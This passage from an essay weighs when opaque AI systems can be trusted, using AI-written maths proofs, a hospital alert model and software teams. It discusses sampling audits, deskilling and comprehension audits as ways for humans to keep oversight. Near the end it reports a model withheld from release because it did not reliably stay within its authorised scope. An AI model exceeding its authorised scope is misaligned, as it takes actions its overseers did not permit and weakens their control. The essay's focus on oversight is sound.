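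Some of the papers are also very hard to read. A mathematician who tried the one on a favourite problem said that as a journal editor he would have put it "straight into the bin", according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be right or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. A mathematician who wants to build on a particular theorem that has no Lean proof still doesn't know whether its proof contains such an error.

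A Lean proof removes most of the checking, but someone still has to confirm that it proves what the paper claims. In September, OpenAI had a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof of this result did not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version solves the problem, but a mathematician who studied the paper to learn the method would be studying an argument that Lean had not checked.

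OpenAI handled its next results differently. According to Inc. Russia, it brought in three specialists, including two who had helped formulate a well-known conjecture about computing time, to coordinate the checking of a claimed disproof of that conjecture. It held back a 1,147-page physics proof until a committee of five physicists was convinced it was correct. Both steps reduce the checking left to everyone else, but the second also prevents anyone outside the committee from finding errors.

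Some of the manuscripts are usable, depending on what the reader needs. A mathematician who only needs to know that a theorem is true can use a paper with a matching Lean proof, even if the paper is badly written. A mathematician who wants to learn a new technique needs a readable argument, so some of the papers are useless to her even if they are correct.

### The case that AI could become intractable

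These two examples support the prediction in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) that the volume of AI output will overwhelm human checking long before any single output is too difficult for an expert. The paper reports that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code had grown while human review comments per line had fallen. It also quotes an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who says he barely looks at raw code any more.

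The trend is real, but fewer comments per line do not prove that reviewers miss more errors. The code might have improved, or automated reviewers might be catching the mistakes that people used to catch. The prediction also depends on people having to check a fixed share of the output themselves. If a program can check most of it reliably, as Lean can for the steps of a proof, the volume matters much less, but few jobs have a checker that reliable.

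People may also lose the ability to check the system. Bodkin and colleagues summarise Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automation can make a system harder to oversee, partly because the people overseeing it lose their mental skills. A nurse who follows the alarm for years gets less practice at judging patients unaided. She would need that skill most when the alarm failed or a patient had an illness missing from its training data, and these are also likely to be the hardest cases. If the hospital kept her on duty as a safeguard, she would become less effective in that role each year.

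Randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, which Bodkin and colleagues cite, provide some evidence for this. Developers who learned a new programming library with AI understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average they did not save a significant amount of time. Because the experiments tested whether people learn a skill, they are better evidence about a new nurse who never learns to assess patients alone than about an experienced nurse who forgets. The loss is not inevitable. Airlines make pilots practise in simulators what the autopilot normally does for them, and a hospital could run practice sessions with the alarm switched off.

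Explanations may become less useful as models grow. Alan Fern of Oregon State University, who led one of the projects in DARPA's explanation programme, told Scientific American that an honest explanation would trace the firing of every node in the network and be "completely uninterpretable to a human". Any explanation that people can read must leave out most of that detail, and must leave out more as the network grows.

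Like Rudin's argument, this is a good reason to distrust a short summary of a whole model, but it does not apply to a counterfactual about one patient. Operators can also check many outputs without an explanation, by looking at the patient, the road or the source document. The difficulty is serious for outputs they cannot check independently, such as a forecast of an unprecedented event.

### The argument from reliability

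People already rely on many things they don't understand. Hardly anyone who uses a computer chip could say what its billions of transistors are doing. Joel Dudley of Mount Sinai in New York led a team that built a system to forecast diagnoses from health records. He told Scientific American that "a huge number of drugs we give are black boxes" and that he was less worried about opacity as long as clinical trials showed the models to be safe.

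Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, compares opaque AI with human specialists. A family that evacuates its home because meteorologists forecast a hurricane acts reasonably, even if it does not understand how they reached the forecast. Ross argues that people want transparency mainly as a sign that a system deserves trust, so using an opaque system may be ethical if they can establish that it deserves trust in some other way.

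All these comparisons depend on checks that opaque AI may lack. The family cannot follow the forecast, but other meteorologists can, and they can challenge it. Ross acknowledges that with very complex models, there may be nobody who understands how each piece of data affects a prediction. Trials measure a drug's effects on people before it reaches patients, and the drug does not change afterwards. A chip's designers can write down what it should do with each instruction and test whether it does, but nobody can write such a specification for recognising every patient who needs a doctor.

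The drug comparison is still the most useful for the hospital, because it sets a standard that the alarm could meet. The alarm would need a trial that measured patient outcomes, and a new trial after any substantial change.

A second argument is that requiring AI systems to explain themselves limits what they can do. Kott, Galaitsi and colleagues (2020), in *Cybertrust*, warn that such a system may be confined to strategies people can recognise, when part of its value lies in finding others. Ross adds that the more a field requires us to know about how a system works, the less likely we are to be allowed to use it there, and that the fields with the strictest requirements are often those where it could do the most good.

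This is a strong objection to requiring a full account of every calculation, but a weaker one to requiring output that people can check. Kott and colleagues themselves want systems to show their confidence and let users change the inputs to see how the recommendation responds. When Kim and Lee used a second model to rewrite solutions in a form that was easier to check, accuracy hardly fell. Concept bottlenecks did lose some accuracy, so the loss depends on the method and the task.

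Kott and colleagues also argue that a person should, on average, follow an AI that is right more often than she is when they disagree. For yes-or-no decisions the arithmetic is correct, but she can often do better. Suppose a nurse and an AI alarm disagree about 100 patients, and the alarm is right about 60 of them. Among the 20 with chronic lung disease, it is right about only 5. If she always follows the alarm, she gets 60 right. If she overrules it only for the lung patients, she gets 70 right (55 of the others plus 15 of the lung patients). Knowing the alarm's record for each kind of patient she can recognise is therefore much more useful to her than knowing its overall record.

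Growing adoption is the weakest of the arguments. He and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which over 70% of developers said they used AI daily, and people would presumably abandon tools that took more time than they saved. But some of this use is not voluntary. They also mention that Shopify made effective use of AI a basic expectation of every employee and that Coinbase fired engineers who did not adopt the tools. Even voluntary use shows only that people think a system is worthwhile, perhaps because they have not noticed its errors.

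### When a track record stops being a guide

The argument from reliability depends on future cases resembling past ones. Finding no errors in 300 checked recommendations gives the hospital reason to expect few errors next month only if the patients, the records and the model stay much the same. A new laboratory machine, a new infection, or a decision to use the alarm on children would weaken the evidence even if the software had not changed. Kott and colleagues note that people often use a system outside the conditions it was designed for because they have nothing else.

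The system may change too. When a supplier retrains the model or replaces it, the 300 checks apply to a product the hospital no longer uses. The new version may well be better on average, but it may also make different mistakes, and nurses who have learned where the old one fails could miss the new ones. Suppliers of language models release new versions every few months, and a proper trial could easily take longer. A hospital that wants to rely on a record should therefore have a contract that lets it keep the version it tested.

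A system's track record may also be too short to reveal rare errors. If a model makes a disastrous mistake once in 10,000 outputs on average, there is about a 90% chance that its first 1,000 outputs will contain none.

A system's record can make it look more reliable than it is. At the software company, the acceptance rate stayed high while people reviewed a smaller share of the code. In the MIT and Motional tests, an emergency braking system stopped the car for cyclists, which hid the fact that the car's planner couldn't detect them. A record can also leave out failures. According to Infobae, Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve, as well as the results. Without the failures, a mathematician can't tell which kinds of problem the model is good at.

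The hospital can protect itself by continuing to check a random sample of recommendations. Suppose 2% are normally wrong, and a nurse checks 100 every week, which takes five hours. The hospital decides in advance to suspend the model if she finds six or more errors. If the error rate stays at 2%, she will find that many by chance in about 1.5% of weeks. If the rate rises to 8%, she will find that many in about 82% of weeks.

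A nurse who checks a sample of the model's recommendations each week can guard against a general decline with little effort, but the method is slow. A model that handles 40 cases an hour around the clock makes 6,720 recommendations a week, and at an error rate of 8%, about 540 of them would be wrong before she finished the weekly count. The sample would also include few patients from any small group. If 3% of patients have chronic lung disease, she would see about three of them a week, so she should check extra cases from groups where the model is likely to have trouble.

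### What the judge can decide

An evaluator can approve a system for use as it is if it has passed the three tests on the kind of case its users will give it and someone keeps checking samples of its output. The argument for approval is strongest when errors do little harm and are easy to reverse. For example, users don't need to know why an email filter put a few wanted messages in the spam folder, because they can look in the folder.

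Limiting where a system is used makes sense when its errors fall mainly in cases that people can recognise beforehand. The hospital might use its alarm on everyone except patients with chronic lung disease. At the software company, adopting AI raised developers' output by about 44% in newer codebases but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. The company could limit AI to its newer codebases and lose little of the benefit.

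If people could catch the errors but checking takes too long, the judge should demand output that is easier to check. For mathematics, that could mean refusing any manuscript without a Lean proof and a written argument that matches it. The supplier does most of the extra work, and some results will arrive later or not at all. For the alarm, it could mean showing the readings that support each call. The hospital should test this with nurses before paying for it, since many explanations have not improved people's decisions.

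A manual fallback is worth maintaining when the system might fail suddenly or conditions might change faster than anyone can retest the system. The fallback requires enough people as well as written instructions. Reviewing 40 sets of notes an hour by hand, at five minutes each, would take more than three nurses, so a hospital that had cut the job to one nurse would have no real fallback.

Those people also need to stay in practice. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits for companies that use AI to develop AI, and the idea would suit other workplaces. An independent auditor picks a piece of work, and the people responsible must explain it without help from AI. They must thoroughly understand its design and behavior, but they don't have to explain what happens inside a neural network beyond what the field generally knows. If they fail, work that depends on it stops until they can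 explain it. Whether such audits would prevent errors remains to be tested. A hospital could try a version of this audit by asking nurses to assess a few patients before they see the alarm's output.

Withdrawal is the right choice when a system can do serious harm before anyone notices, and neither narrowing its scope nor making its output easier to check would prevent that harm. This can be true even of a system whose workings are readable. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The testers could see what the model had done wrong. The problem was its reliability, and a fully readable model that behaved the same way would have been just as unfit for release.

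Anyone deciding whether a system is too opaque to use should also compare it with what would replace it. Going by the hospital's trial, taking the alarm off the ward would prevent 5 unnecessary calls but lead to 11 more missed patients.
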